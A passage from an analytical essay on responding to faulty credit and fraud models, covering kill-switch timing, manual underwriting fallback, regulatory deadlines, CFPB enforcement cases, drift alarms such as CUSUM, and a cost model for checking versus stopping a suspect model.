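A team can compare how long a useful check takes with how long it has before the wrong decisions become permanent. In trading, no useful check takes less than a few seconds, so a router or algorithm that breaches its limits should stop automatically. The same goes for an agent that can move money, and for any faulty model that sends instant payments by itself. A fraud filter also acts fast, but it needs to be replaced with its tested substitute rather than just stopped, because the bank can't reverse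 the thefts that would get through with no filter running.

There is also a good case for stopping a faulty collections system immediately, although the harm often grows slowly. The lender can still collect an overdue debt later, so it loses little by pausing new messages and referrals for a day, but it can't take back a threat sent to the wrong person. Meghji's warning about taking collections offline makes sense if the same system also takes repayments or handles requests for more time to pay, and the lender should keep those parts running.

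A lender can usually take an hour or two to check its loan decisions if it holds both refusal letters and contracts in the meantime. An applicant who would have been wrongly refused at 9:10 then gets a correct answer at 11:00. A lender that promises money in 90 seconds would have to suspend that promise first.

With account freezes, the bank can take a short time to check the model, but it should start helping affected customers immediately, for example by letting them confirm their identity by phone and regain access. Lifting all freezes at once might also release accounts that thieves control.

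Small errors spread over many people, as at Equifax and Hello Digit, leave time for a proper check before the firm interrupts the service. They are also the easiest to leave for too long, because the harm in any single hour doesn't look serious. Equifax's error affected about 1,100 people every hour, so the check needs a deadline after which the firm rolls back or restricts the model, even if staff still can't explain the fault.

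## What manual fallback costs and whether it decides better

When a lender stops its model, applications keep arriving and have to be decided another way. If staff take over, long queues form, but the evidence is mixed on whether decisions get worse. People who would keep the model running expect both problems, while those who would stop it tend to assume that experienced staff can take over for a while.

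Duffus and May (2026) argue in *Who Is Authorized to Shut Off the Bank's AI?* that a kill switch exists only on paper if managers won't use it because they fear essential work would stop. A lender can use some arithmetic to start testing whether its staff could take over.

### Forty underwriters and 1,200 applications an hour

Suppose the lender has forty underwriters, the staff who assess loan applications, and each can decide four an hour. Together they decide 160 of the 1,200 applications that arrive every hour, or about 13%, and the other 1,040 join a queue. After a five-hour stop, 5,200 applications are waiting. Even if the model then takes every new application, the underwriters need another 32.5 hours to clear the queue, which is about four eight-hour working days.

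If the alarm turns out to be false, the model can probably score the whole queue in minutes, and nobody waits much more than five hours. The 32.5 hours apply if the lender trusts the model with new applications but not with the held ones. That could happen if the credit bureau can't resend its data for those five hours and staff have to look up each report themselves.

Underwriters would need 1,500 staff hours to decide all 6,000 applications from the five hours, which costs $75,000 at $50 an hour. Lost business probably costs more. The lender would normally approve 2,080 of the 5,200 people in the queue. If a quarter of those borrow elsewhere while they wait, and each loan would have earned $500, the lender loses $260,000.

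Staff then have to reconcile the records. Some applicants will have applied twice, some will have a decision in a spreadsheet but not in the main system, and some will have received a letter that a later decision contradicts. Checking the 6,000 files at three minutes each takes 300 staff hours, or 7.5 hours for each of the forty underwriters.

The underwriters are also the people best able to compare files with the bureau's reports, so assigning them to search for the cause leaves fewer to work through the queue. Taking four of them off the queue for the whole five hours would leave 80 more people waiting. About that many people join the queue every five minutes, so the team should reassign the four if it expects their work to shorten the stop by more than five minutes.

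### Who waits

Although the queue is unavoidable, the lender can choose which applications to handle first. Suppose half of the 5,200 applications take five minutes each and the other half take 25, for the usual average of 15. The table gives waits in working hours from the end of the stop.

| Order of work | Average wait | Who does worst |
|---|---|---|
| Oldest first | 16.3 hours | People who applied just before the model came back, who wait up to 32.5 hours |
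| Urgent cases first, if they are a tenth of the queue | 1.6 hours for urgent cases, 17.9 for the rest | People who don't say that their need is urgent |
| Quickest cases first | 2.7 hours for quick cases, 19 for slow ones | People with short or unusual credit histories |

Putting urgent cases first is worthwhile because everyone else waits only about 1.6 hours longer. Applicants will soon learn to call every request urgent, so the lender should ask for evidence it can check, such as a garage's repair bill.

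Taking the quickest cases first cuts the overall average wait to about 11 hours, which will look best in a report to management. But it puts young people and recent immigrants near the back, since they often have short credit histories, which take longer to review. A US lender should check that this order doesn't disadvantage a group that fair lending law protects.

### The 30-day notice rule

A long queue can also make a lender miss a legal deadline. Regulation B, which implements the US Equal Credit Opportunity Act, gives a lender 30 days from receiving a completed application to notify the applicant of its decision. An application is complete once the lender has all the information it regularly uses, including credit reports. The 30 days may not start while a credit bureau's report is missing, though the lender must make a reasonable effort to obtain it. If the lender refuses credit, it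 must give specific reasons or tell the applicant how to get them. Many lenders produce those reasons from the model's output, so underwriters working without the model need to record their own.

The five-hour stop would keep delays well within the legal deadline, but a one-day stop could push them up to it. If applications kept arriving at 1,200 an hour around the clock, the lender would receive 28,800 in a day, and the underwriters would decide 1,280 of them in an eight-hour shift. The remaining 27,520 would take them another 21.5 working days, or about 30 calendar days. The last applicants would hear from the lender at about the legal deadline, even if the model decided all new applications from the second day.

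Regulation B excuses inadvertent errors, meaning mechanical, electronic or clerical ones that happen despite reasonable precautions. A backlog caused by deliberately stopping a model probably wouldn't qualify, so the lender should move any application to the front of the queue once it is, say, 20 days old.

The deadlines for disputed payments are tighter. The CFPB's *Consent Order* (2022) against Bank of America explains that when a customer reports an unauthorised electronic payment, the bank has ten business days to investigate. It can take 45 calendar days, or 90 in some cases, if it provisionally credits the disputed amount within those ten business days. Provisional credit is a sensible way to handle a queue, because the customer has the money while the bank works through its cases. Bank of America sometimes missed all three deadlines.

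### Automated and human underwriting compared

The best direct comparison of human and automated lending decisions comes from a large American car lender that introduced an automated system in 2013. *Rise of the Machines* (Jansen, Nguyen and Shams, 2025) studies an experiment in which the lender randomly assigned each application, with equal probability, to the system or to its human underwriters. About 2 million applications from 4,000 dealerships led to roughly 140,000 loans.

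The automated system's loans earned 10.2% more profit and had a 6.8% lower default rate. Jansen and colleagues put the gaps at 2.7 percentage points for profit and 1.6 percentage points for defaults. The system also charged about 0.44 percentage points more interest, so some of the extra profit came from borrowers paying more.

Many of the loans hadn't ended when Jansen and colleagues measured the results, so they used a model to predict how those loans would turn out. That is a slightly awkward way to compare people with a model, but the gaps were about the same among the nearly 19,000 loans that didn't need predictions.

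The published abstract of *Rise of the Machines* reports that people and the automated system performed about equally on simple, low-risk loans, but people did much worse on risky and complicated ones. Incentives seem to explain part of this gap. The lender required special approval and a higher interest rate when a risky borrower's loan exceeded 125% of the car's value. Human underwriters, who were competing with other lenders for each loan, seemed to favour risky borrowers just under that limit. Among these loans, the automated system's default rate after three years was 8 percentage points lower. A lender that switches to manual decisions during an incident should therefore suspend any bonus that depends on the number of loans approved.

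In the running example, human error of this size would cost the lender much less than the $260,000 of lost business. If 4% of its borrowers normally default and its underwriters approve 2,400 of the 6,000 applications, there would be 96 defaults with a sound model and about 103 with the underwriters, given the 6.8% gap. Seven extra defaults on $8,000 loans would cost $56,000 if the lender recovered nothing.

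That calculation compares underwriters with a working model, as the experiment did. In an incident, underwriters only have to do better than the faulty model. If 180 of every 660 approvals are mistakes and 30% of the wrongly approved borrowers default, the overall default rate rises from 4% to about 11%. Even fairly unskilled underwriters would do better than that, provided they read the bureau's own reports instead of relying on the data that misled the model.

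### Adding people to a model

In *Machine + Man*, Costello, Down and Mehta (2019) ran an experiment with 428 trade creditors, which are suppliers that let business customers pay later. All received machine-generated credit scores and recommended credit limits. A random half also got a slider to raise or lower the limit based on what they knew about the customer.

Missed payments fell 13% more among the suppliers with the slider. The benefit came from private companies without social media accounts, which the model had little information about. The suppliers with the slider had worse payment results from customers that many suppliers were competing for, perhaps because they accepted more risk to win sales. Costello and colleagues followed the loans for only two months, and Costello sat on the advisory board of the company that supplied the scores.

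The paper says its experiment was not designed to compare the model with human judgment. Every supplier still had the model's score, so the result supports having staff review a model's proposals more than it supports working without the model.

*The Value of Man in AI + Man* (Chen, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) examines a company in China that lends to small businesses, where loan officers made decisions with the help of AI recommendations. The officers added more profit when the decision drew on soft information, such as an impression of the owner's character, and less when their own interests conflicted with the company's. Slides for the study, *The Value of Man in AI and Man*, describe a company that relied on people until 2020, then on AI alone, and brought loan officers back in mid-2023. A lender can evidently restore human judgement after more than two years without it, but this company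 did not do so during an incident.

Tian Lu of Arizona State University found in a field experiment that loan officers made more accurate and fairer decisions when they were encouraged to question the AI's recommendations, as ASU News' *Keeping tabs on the algorithm* (2026) reported. Managers should therefore ask staff in the lender's human review stage to look for a reason to disagree with each of the model's proposals. This will slow the work, so the lender should measure the pace in a drill before it relies on the figure of four decisions an hour.

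### When the model no longer fits the world

None of these experiments tested a faulty model. The nearest evidence comes from the pandemic, when models trained on ordinary years were suddenly used in very different conditions. *When Models Fail* (Khoei, 2025), which had not been through journal review, compared automated and manual US car loans before and after Covid-19 began.

Lenders don't normally assign borrowers to people or models at random, so Khoei used credit score cut-offs. At Nissan's finance arm, for example, the chance of an automated decision jumped by 16 percentage points at a score of 720. Borrowers just above and just below that score are very similar, so a difference in their defaults probably reflects how the lender decided. Volkswagen's finance arm had two such cut-offs, and the comparison covered about 180,000 loans.

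Khoei found no clear difference in default rates between automated and manual loans before the pandemic. Afterwards, the default rate for automated loans was 3.6 percentage points higher within one year and 14.3 points higher within three. The three-year figure looks too high, because only 2.7% of loans in the comparison defaulted in that time. A second comparison gave a more believable result, with three-year default rates at fully automated lenders rising 2.6 points relative to those at lenders that used both methods. The two groups of lenders may also have differed in other ways.

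Khoei found that manually underwritten loans became smaller and shorter than automated ones. Khoei attributes this to underwriters realising that payment holidays and government support were making credit scores look better than they should, and that some industries were about to lay people off. The models couldn't account for this until new repayment data arrived. The gap later narrowed, probably because lenders updated their models.

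This is the best evidence that people can decide better than a failing model, but it concerns a widely reported change in the world. Underwriters may have no such advantage when the cause is a software error that doesn't show in the file.

Limited capacity also constrained manual fallback during the pandemic. Lenders that used both automated and manual decisions moved only 2.6 percentage points of their loans from automated to manual. Khoei attributes this to their underwriters already being busy and new ones taking a long time to train. Fully automated lenders had no manual process to expand.

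### How staff lose the skill

The underwriters in these comparisons assessed loans every day, but staff who take over from a model after two years of watching it may do worse. The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described this problem in *Ironies of Automation* (1983), a paper about industrial plants and aircraft cockpits.

Bainbridge observed that people lose skills they don't use, so an experienced operator who has spent years monitoring an automatic system may have become inexperienced at doing the job by hand. People also recall knowledge more easily when they use it often, and they learn by acting and seeing the result. Yet the operator has to take over when something has gone wrong, which calls for more skill than usual. Bainbridge also warned that later operators wouldn't have the manual experience that the first generation of automated systems relied on.

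An underwriter who approves a bad loan won't see the result for months, whereas an operator returning to manual control of a chemical plant can watch the temperature respond. The underwriter could work through an entire incident without learning whether a single decision was right. Underwriters do have time to look things up, though, and don't need a pilot's reflexes. Bainbridge's argument makes a loss of skill likely in lending, but a lender can't use it to estimate how much worse its staff will be after a year or two.

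Bainbridge suggested that operators take manual control briefly in each shift, or practise on simulators. The lender could send a random 2% of its applications to staff, who would decide them without seeing the model's score. These 24 applications an hour would occupy six underwriters, and all forty could take turns. Their wages would cost about $300 an hour. Staff would stay in practice, and the lender would know how fast they work and how often their borrowers default compared with the model's.

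If the model decides the easy applications and refers only the unusual ones, staff become good at unusual files but may forget what an ordinary one looks like. This matters in an incident, when most of the files are ordinary.

### Fixed rules or last year's model

Software that applies fixed rules avoids the capacity problem because it can decide 1,200 applications an hour, and staff can understand and check the rules in an afternoon. For example, the lender could approve anyone with a credit score above 740 and debt payments below 30% of income, and refuse anyone with a score below 580.

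A lender could also split applications between the rules and its staff. If the rules settle 1,040 applications an hour, staff can take the 160 in between without a queue forming. But those 160 are likely to be the difficult cases, where the underwriters in the car loan experiment did worst. The suppliers with the slider did best on customers the model had little information about, but they had dealt with those customers and could still see the model's score. A lender whose staff have never met its applicants is probably more like the car lender, so it might do better to hold the most difficult cases until the model is running again.

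Rules are also crude. A lender using a cut-off of 580 would refuse a borrower with a lower score who went bankrupt six years ago and has paid every bill since, even though a model can take that record into account. Where the rules would refuse the kind of applicant the model normally approves, the lender could offer a decision within a few days instead of refusing outright.

An earlier version of the model makes finer distinctions than rules do and has a record that the lender can check. But it can also fail in more ways than rules can. It may need data in a format the lender no longer uses, and because it was trained on earlier borrowers, its predictions may already have been getting worse when the lender replaced it.

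The lender can find out by keeping the earlier version running in shadow mode. If the two versions disagree on 5% of applications in normal times, staff could review all 60 disagreements an hour. A sudden rise in disagreement would also be an early warning that something had changed in one of the versions.

The Reserve Bank of India expects some firms to keep retired models as backups. Its draft asks lenders to keep a retired model in their records for at least ten years after it goes out of use or stops serving as a backup, whichever is later. A model in the records may no longer run, so the lender would have to test that separately. If the substitute is new, the extra limits and monitoring the Federal Reserve suggests for unvalidated models should apply.

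### Bank of America's three flags

A crude rule that protects the firm at the customer's expense can do a lot of damage. During the pandemic, Bank of America issued prepaid debit cards carrying unemployment benefits for 12 American states. When a cardholder reported a payment they hadn't made, staff could compare its location with where the cardholder lived, check cash machine footage or call the cardholder.

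Reports surged in the summer of 2020. In an internal presentation in September, the bank acknowledged that finding fraud would require a detailed review of accounts, which was "unmanageable" given the volume. On 28 September the bank introduced an automated filter with three warning signs. If a claim matched any of them, the bank rejected it without further investigation and normally froze the account. Someone who reported a $600 theft could therefore lose both the $600 and access to the rest of their benefits.

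The filter, which the CFPB described as "a simple set of flags" that set a low bar for freezing accounts, was a substitute for overloaded staff, not for a broken model. But a bank that had just stopped a model would face the same pressure. By the CFPB's count, the bank used the filter to wrongly reject about 188,000 claims before it stopped relying on it alone in June 2021. People went weeks or months without their benefits, and some faced eviction or lost their cars. The bank consented to the order without admitting or denying the findings.

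The order doesn't include the number of fraudulent claims the filter correctly stopped, so nobody can work out its error rate from the published figures. Benefit fraud was a real danger in 2020, and some filter may have been necessary. The worst failings came after the filter flagged someone.

In California, the bank generally told people with frozen accounts to prove their identity to the state's employment agency, which it hadn't warned about the filter. The agency couldn't handle the work the bank had in effect passed to it. In July 2020 it had about 1,400 staff for an average of 6.7 million calls a week, and in August it was resolving only 1% of calls. People could avoid the agency only if their complaints of hardship reached the bank's executives through a politician, a lawyer, a legal aid group or the press.

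The bank's own phone lines weren't much better. From September to December 2020, callers across the country waited more than an hour on average to reach someone who could take a claim. The bank also applied the filter to old claims and reversed more than 11,000 refunds it had already approved in California. Until at least December 2021, it corrected those reversals only when customers asked.

In March 2021 the bank began to block cards instead of freezing accounts, and people could remove a block by proving their identity to the bank itself. The filter still used the same warning signs, but its mistakes were now much easier to undo. The order also barred the bank from rejecting a claim or freezing one of these accounts solely because of an automated filter's result, and imposed a $100 million penalty.

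### Wells Fargo's frozen accounts

Employee review at Wells Fargo did not prevent harm to more than a million customers. The CFPB's *Consent Order* (2022) against the bank covers account freezes from at least 2011 to October 2016. An automated system flagged accounts that might have received a fraudulent deposit and passed them to employees for review. When the bank believed, largely because of the system, that a deposit was fraudulent, it typically froze the whole account and the customer's other accounts. Customers went without their money for at least two weeks on average.

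In its press release, the CFPB blamed "a faulty automated filter", but its order focuses more on the bank's response. A bank can hold the suspicious deposit and leave the rest of the account open. If a customer with $2,400 pays in a doubtful cheque for $900, a hold blocks $900, while a freeze blocks $3,300 and stops the rent payment. The same filter errors would have done far less harm if the bank had used holds. Wells Fargo later adopted them where they were enough to prevent further fraud, and it agreed to pay the affected customers more than $160 million, or around $160 each. The CFPB has since ended the order, according to PYMNTS's *CFPB Terminates 2022 Consent Order Against Wells Fargo*.

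A bank that replaces a failing fraud model with a simple rule should therefore limit what the rule can block, give customers a quick way to challenge a blocked payment, and have enough staff to handle those challenges. If the rule blocks 1,000 payments an hour, three in ten lead to a call, and each call takes ten minutes, the bank needs 50 people ready to answer the phones before it switches the rule on.

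## How much evidence to wait for

Waiting does harm only if the model is faulty. When an incident begins, the team has only an alarm, and it can either act on the alarm or take time to check it. To choose, the team needs to know how often alarms are wrong and what it could learn by waiting.

### Why the first evidence is weak

Evidence is incomplete mainly because outcomes arrive late. *Evidence Sufficiency Under Delayed Ground Truth* (Solozobov, 2026) calls this delay a "blind period", which for card fraud lasts days or weeks, until customers report payments they didn't make. During this period the firm can't measure its model's accuracy, so it has to watch for indirect signs, such as a change in the scores or the incoming data.

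An accuracy alarm can be useless if outcomes arrive even a month late. *Causal Parametric Drift Simulation* (2026) reports a test on a mental-health model whose performance declined over 20 steps. The alarm was set to go off once the model's precision, the share of its positive predictions that are correct, had fallen by more than 5%. It went off shortly after the decline began when outcomes were immediate, and several steps later when they arrived a week (four steps) late. When they arrived a month (18 steps) late, the simulation ended before the alarm went off.

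Indirect signs are quicker, but they can flag harmless changes and miss harmful ones. Solozobov took about 590,000 card transactions, introduced various changes and hid the outcomes for 30 to 180 days. The indirect signs revealed every change in the kind of transactions coming in, but none of the changes where transactions looked the same and only their relation to fraud differed. For the lender, this means that a competitor's closure could set off an alarm without doing any harm, while fraudsters who had learned to imitate good applicants might set off none.

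Evidence also becomes less useful over time, even when nothing changes. Solozobov scores how well the available evidence can support a decision, from 0 to 1, and treats anything below 0.5 as too little. By day 60, the score was 0.418 for an unchanged model and 0.242 for one whose inputs no longer meant what they used to. Solozobov chose the weights behind these figures, so they are more useful as an illustration than as a measurement.

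With generative models, there may also be no faulty line of code to find, and the team may lack the records to look for other causes. Microsoft points out that AI systems often keep few logs, delete them early and remove identifying details to protect privacy, so investigators may not be able to tell what a customer saw. It advises teams to accept some ambiguity instead of "stalling until certainty arrives". A lender that stores every application and score is in a much better position to investigate than one whose AI agent negotiates repayments by chat.

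The lender should begin with evidence that doesn't depend on outcomes. Sadeghian, Shafaei and colleagues (2026), in *Retrain, Alert, or Rollback?*, warn that an alarm based on error rates can fail to distinguish corrupted data from a real change in the world. The lender can check the incoming data immediately, for example by tracking the share of applications with no recorded debts, before the outcomes needed to measure accuracy are known.

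### A good alarm that is mostly false

Suppose the lender's model has a fault on one day in a hundred, and its alarm goes off on 90% of the faulty days and 2% of the sound ones. In 1,000 days there are 10 faulty days, and the alarm catches 9. It also goes off on about 20 of the 990 sound days. So only 9 of about 29 alarms, or 31%, signal a real fault.

This is because sound days are much more common than faulty ones. If the lender improved its model until it had a fault on only one day in a thousand, the same alarm would be right only about 4% of the time when it went off. Staff would learn to ignore it, even though it detected faults as well as before.

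A second piece of evidence can quickly change the estimated chance of a fault. Suppose a recent software release precedes 60% of real faults but only 10% of false alarms. If the change log shows a recent release, the chance of a fault rises from 31% to about 73%, and if it doesn't, the chance falls to about 17%. Checking the log takes a few minutes and is far more informative than watching the approval rate for a little longer.

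Firms often increase the number of false alarms by checking small groups. Singh (2026), in *When Drift Detectors Cry Wolf*, tested five common detectors on census income data over 30 simulated days. Each day's batch came from the same data as the reference, so every alarm was false. The population stability index, widely used in credit scoring, gave an alarm on all 30 days with batches of 50 people, on about 12 days with batches of 150, on fewer than two with batches of 200, and never with batches of 300.

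The index sorts customers into bands, often ten, and compares each band's share of customers with its share in a reference period. With only 50 customers, chance alone gives an average index of about 0.18, just below the usual alarm level of 0.2. A firm that watches a dozen characteristics, such as age and income, will therefore see at least one exceed 0.2 on almost any day. With 200 customers, the average falls to about 0.045. The lender receives 200 applications every ten minutes, but a region that supplies 5% of them takes more than three hours to reach 200.

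A detector that rarely goes off isn't necessarily better. One that Singh tested gave almost no false alarms but missed nearly every real change. Another, the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, gave few false alarms and caught the largest changes on up to 90% of days. The experiment doesn't demonstrate Singh's conclusion that stricter thresholds greatly reduce false alarms, because the counts in the detailed results are identical with and without them, though the conclusion is plausible in general.

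### Page's cumulative sum test

The lender can get both fewer false alarms and faster detection by using its recent history. The cumulative sum test, or CUSUM, which the statistician E. S. Page introduced in 1954, does this. According to teaching slides from the University of the Aegean, charts that judge each observation alone work for large, abrupt shifts but ignore the information in the observations just before.

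Suppose the lender counts the approvals in each batch of 100 applications, which takes five minutes. It expects 40 and wants to notice a rise to 46.

1. Staff or software subtract 43, the midpoint between 40 and 46, from the number of approvals.
2. They add the result to a running total.
3. If the total is below zero, they reset it to zero.
4. They raise the alarm when the total passes 25.

| Batch | Approvals | Amount added | Running total |
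|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 41 | −2 | 0 |
| 2 | 44 | 1 | 1 |
| 3 | 47 | 4 | 5 |
| 4 | 43 | 0 | 5 |
| 5 | 49 | 6 | 11 |
| 6 | 48 | 5 | 16 |
| 7 | 46 | 3 | 19 |
| 8 | 50 | 7 | 26 |

None of these batches is unusual on its own, since even the highest count, 50, would occur by chance about every three hours. But seven fairly high batches in a row are unusual, and the total passes 25 after 40 minutes.

If the normal approval rate is steady, the CUSUM test gives a false alarm about every ten days and detects a rise to 46% in about 45 minutes on average. Waiting instead for a single batch with 55 approvals gives a false alarm every second day and takes nearly two hours to detect the same rise. CUSUM needs two or three batches to detect a jump to 55%.

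Raising the alarm level reduces false alarms but delays detection. If the lender raises it from 25 to 35, false alarms fall to about one every four months, and detecting a rise to 46% takes 17 minutes longer. Suppose each false alarm leads to a stop that costs $20,000, and a faulty model does $40,000 of harm an hour. The higher level then saves about $670,000 a year on false alarms and adds about $11,000 to the cost of each real fault. A firm that stops its model on every alarm should therefore accept a slightly slower alarm.

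*State-of-the-Art in Sequential Change-Point Detection* (2011) also describes the general task as minimising the loss from delay while keeping the loss from false alarms within a limit. The mathematician Gary Lorden made this precise in 1971. Among all tests with at least a certain average time between false alarms, he looked for the one with the shortest average delay in the worst case. *Beyond boundaries* (2024) explains that CUSUM comes close to the best possible result by that standard.

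These results measure delay in observations, not hours. *Sequential (Quickest) Change Detection* (2021) gives the example of a 60-observation delay, which lasts two months at one observation a day but one second at 60 a second. The same test may be fast enough for a card network and far too slow for a small mortgage lender. The lender also needs a realistic normal rate. If approvals always rise on Mondays, a fixed figure of 40 will produce an alarm every Monday.

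### Alarms that respond to harm

CUSUM on the approval rate detects a change, which may be harmless. *Tracking the risk of a deployed model and detecting harmful distribution shifts* (Podkopaev and Ramdas, 2021) proposes an alarm for a rise in the model's error rate instead. Before launch, the firm measures the error rate on cases whose outcomes it knows and calculates the highest true rate that would fit the result. After launch, it keeps calculating the lowest true rate that would fit the outcomes so far. It raises the alarm when the second figure exceeds the first by more than it has decided to tolerate.

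Suppose a model was wrong in 10% of its test cases, and its true error rate could be as high as 12.5%. If the firm tolerates an increase of 5 percentage points, it raises the alarm when the lowest plausible error rate in live use is above 17.5%. If 25 of the first 100 live decisions are wrong, the firm doesn't raise the alarm, because with so few cases the true rate might be only 12%. If a quarter of decisions are still wrong after 500 cases, the lowest plausible rate is about 19%, so the firm raises the alarm.

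The firm can check the results as often as it likes. If errors stay within the tolerance, the chance of ever getting a false alarm remains below a limit the firm sets in advance, such as 5%. An ordinary statistical test keeps false alarms below the limit only if the firm checks once. When Podkopaev and Ramdas simulated an ordinary test with a 10% limit and repeated it as data arrived, the false alarm rate soon exceeded 10%.

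They also showed how poorly people can judge which changes matter. They trained a model to read handwritten digits, then blurred the images, drew zigzags over them or moved the digits slightly. Only moving the digits consistently harmed the model's accuracy, though it probably looks like the least serious change to a person.

The method needs the outcomes of decisions, which can arrive late or for only some cases. Also, when conditions keep changing, it tracks the average error rate since monitoring began, so a long good record can hide a new fault. If the model makes 10,000 decisions with 10% errors and the rate then jumps to 30%, it will make another 6,000 decisions before the average reaches 17.5%. As a remedy, Podkopaev and Ramdas describe starting a new test at every point in time and raising the alarm when any of the tests does. This no longer limits the probability of ever raising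 a false alarm, but it still guarantees a minimum average time between false alarms.

*Sequential change detection via backward confidence sequences* (2023), a later paper on the same problem, offers a test that, on average, detects a fault sooner when the harm is greater. A response team would want this because it can tolerate taking longer to find a small fault.

Amoukou, Bewley and colleagues at J.P. Morgan (2024) tried to detect harmful shifts without needing outcomes. In *Sequential Harmful Shift Detection Without Labels*, they train a second model to predict where the first will make large errors. The second model can be inaccurate as long as it mostly ranks risky cases above safe ones. The firm tracks the share of incoming cases that the second model rates as risky and raises an alarm when that share rises too far.

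In one set of experiments, which included home-equity credit data, Amoukou and colleagues removed certain groups from the training data and gradually brought them back. The method detected 83% of the harmful changes, and 11% of its alarms were false. On census data from different American states and years, which is closer to real conditions, about 2% of alarms were false, but the method detected only 48% of the harmful changes. When it detected one, it needed about 430 cases on average, which is how many applications the lender receives in some 20 minutes.

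The absence of an alarm is therefore weak evidence that a model is sound. The guarantee against false alarms also holds only if safe cases don't start to look risky more often than before. A second model that receives only the inputs can't detect when the same inputs begin to mean something different, so it has the same blind spot that Solozobov found.

*Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts* (Zhang, Cai and colleagues, 2026) describes a middle course, which combines a few true outcomes with many estimated ones. For example, at the bank whose fraud model suddenly blocks 1,000 payments an hour, a second model estimates that 80% of the blocked payments are honest. Staff then call 50 of the customers and find that 45 of their payments (90%) were honest, while the second model had estimated 39 (78%). The model's estimate for those 50 payments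 was 12 points too low, so the bank adds 12 points to the overall estimate and gets 92%.

The correction works even if the second model is poor, but the bank then has to make more calls. Zhang and colleagues tested their method on images, language models and telecoms equipment, but not on payments. The method suits fraud detection better than lending, because a customer can confirm within a minute whether a payment was genuine, while a call to a borrower can't establish whether she will default next year.

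### The price of checking first

However good the alarm, the team still has to decide whether to stop the model before or after checking it. Six quantities are enough for a first estimate:

- p is the chance that the model is faulty.
- H is the harm a faulty model does in an hour.
- F is the extra hourly cost of the fallback, compared with a sound model.
- S is the one-off cost of stopping, such as reconciling records afterwards.
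- T is the number of hours until the team diagnoses and repairs the fault.
- t is the number of hours for a check that shows whether a fault exists, though not what caused it.

Suppose p is 0.3, about the value the lender's alarm gave. The fallback costs $6,000 an hour, stopping costs $20,000, diagnosis takes five hours, and the check takes half an hour.

| Choice | Average cost | If H is $40,000 | If H is $400,000 |
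|---|---|---|---|
| Keep running until diagnosis | pHT | $60,000 | $600,000 |
| Check while running, and stop if staff confirm a fault | p(Ht + S + F(T − t)) | $20,100 | $74,100 |
| Stop, check, and resume if staff find no fault | S + Ft + pF(T − t) | $31,100 | $31,100 |

If the team checks while the model runs, it loses nothing when the model is sound. When the model is faulty, the losses come from half an hour of harm, the stop, and four and a half hours of fallback. If the team stops the model first, there are always losses from the stop and half an hour of fallback, but the remaining fallback adds to them only if there is a fault.

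The cost of the remaining fallback, pF(T − t), is the same for both, so it cancels out. Checking while running is cheaper only if

pHt < (1 − p)S + Ft

The left side is the average harm the model causes during the check. The right side is the average cost of stopping a sound model, plus the cost of using the fallback during the check. With these figures, the right side is $17,000, and the two sides are equal when H is about $113,000 an hour. The team should check first if H is below that and stop the model first if H is above it.

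By the same rule, stopping first becomes the better choice when p, the chance that the alarm is real, exceeds (S + Ft) ÷ (S + Ht). This threshold is 57.5% if the harm is $40,000 an hour and about 10% if it is $400,000 an hour, so an alarm with a 31% chance of being real justifies stopping first only in the second case.

A check is worth a delay only if its result could change what the team does. At losses of $40,000 an hour, the change log is worth reading before acting, because a recent release would raise the chance of a fault to 73% and justify an immediate stop. At $400,000 an hour, the team should stop whether the chance is 73% or 17%, so the log can wait until the model is off.

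Keeping the model running during a slow check may not be worthwhile. At $40,000 an hour, the team should stop the model before checking if the check will take longer than about 2 hours 20 minutes. At $400,000 an hour, the limit is about seven minutes.

When the harm is small, the team may do best to keep the system running. In this example, if a fault does less than about $10,400 of harm an hour, stopping the system and using the fallback would cost more than the fault, even if the fault is confirmed.

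The earlier figures for the lender give a closer result. Its 180 mistaken approvals cost $432,000 an hour once the money has gone out. Manual fallback cost it about $67,000 an hour in wages and lost business, and reconciling the records cost another $15,000. With a 30% chance of a fault and a half-hour check, leaving the system running during the check causes an average loss of $64,800, while stopping it first costs an average of $44,000. Stopping first is still better, and the difference is larger than this calculation shows, since few applicants would go elsewhere over a half-hour wait.

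Evidence from outside finance also suggests that the best response depends on costs. Sadeghian and colleagues compared a cautious policy, which could retrain a model, alert staff or roll back, with six simpler ones on 13 data streams. No policy was best in every case. The cautious policy tested every retrained model in a trial before full use. When retraining cost no more than a single wrong prediction, dropping that trial improved the overall result on 11 of the 13 streams.

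### When the check is wrong

The calculation assumes that the check is always right, but real checks are sometimes wrong. The lender's replay of last month's applications, for instance, misses any fault in the live data feed.

Suppose the check misses one fault in five and wrongly reports a fault in one sound model in ten. At $40,000 an hour, the average cost of checking while running rises from $20,100 to about $31,400, and the average cost of stopping first rises from $31,100 to about $42,200. Checking while running is still cheaper, by almost the same margin, because a wrong result from the check adds a similar cost in both cases.

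At $400,000 an hour, restarting the model after a clean check is dangerous because the check is unreliable. Stopping the model, checking it and restarting it after a clean result costs about $139,400 on average, compared with $50,000 for keeping it off until the team has a diagnosis.

A clean result lowers the chance of a fault from 30% to about 9%. The model's expected harm is then about $35,000 an hour, compared with $6,000 for the fallback, so the model should stay off. If a faulty model would instead cause $40,000 of harm an hour, the expected harm would be about $3,500 an hour, and the team should restart it. In general, the team should restart the model when the remaining chance of a fault, multiplied by the hourly harm from a faulty model (H), is less than the hourly harm from the fallback (F).

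### Losses nobody can reverse

An estimate of hourly harm should separate mistakes the firm can correct from those it can't. If the lender sends money at 5 p.m., staff can cancel a mistaken 10 a.m. approval for about $15. The harm is then about $2,700 an hour, and the lender should check before stopping the system, provided it will finish checking well before 5 p.m. If it sends money within 90 seconds of approval, the same fault causes $432,000 of harm an hour, and the lender should stop the system before checking.

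Averages are also a poor guide to losses that would ruin the firm. A 1% chance of losing $50 million adds $500,000 to the average cost, but a firm with $40 million of capital wouldn't survive the loss. Such a firm should stop the system earlier than the formula implies, much as people insure their houses even though the average policyholder pays in more than she gets back.

### A fallback that does harm

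The fallback in the example costs only $6,000 an hour, but turning off a fraud filter can cost as much as leaving a faulty one on. If the fallback (F) and the faulty system (H) each cost $40,000 an hour, running until diagnosis costs $60,000 on average, checking while running costs $66,000, and stopping first costs $94,000. The stop adds $20,000 without preventing any losses.

The result is similar if the fallback shares the model's fault. The team should therefore estimate F separately for a sound and a faulty model, or choose a fallback that doesn't use the suspect data.

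### When nobody knows how long diagnosis will take

The time to diagnosis is the hardest of the six quantities to estimate, but it cancels out when the team compares checking before stopping with checking after. It matters if the team plans to run the model, or keep it off, until the cause is known.

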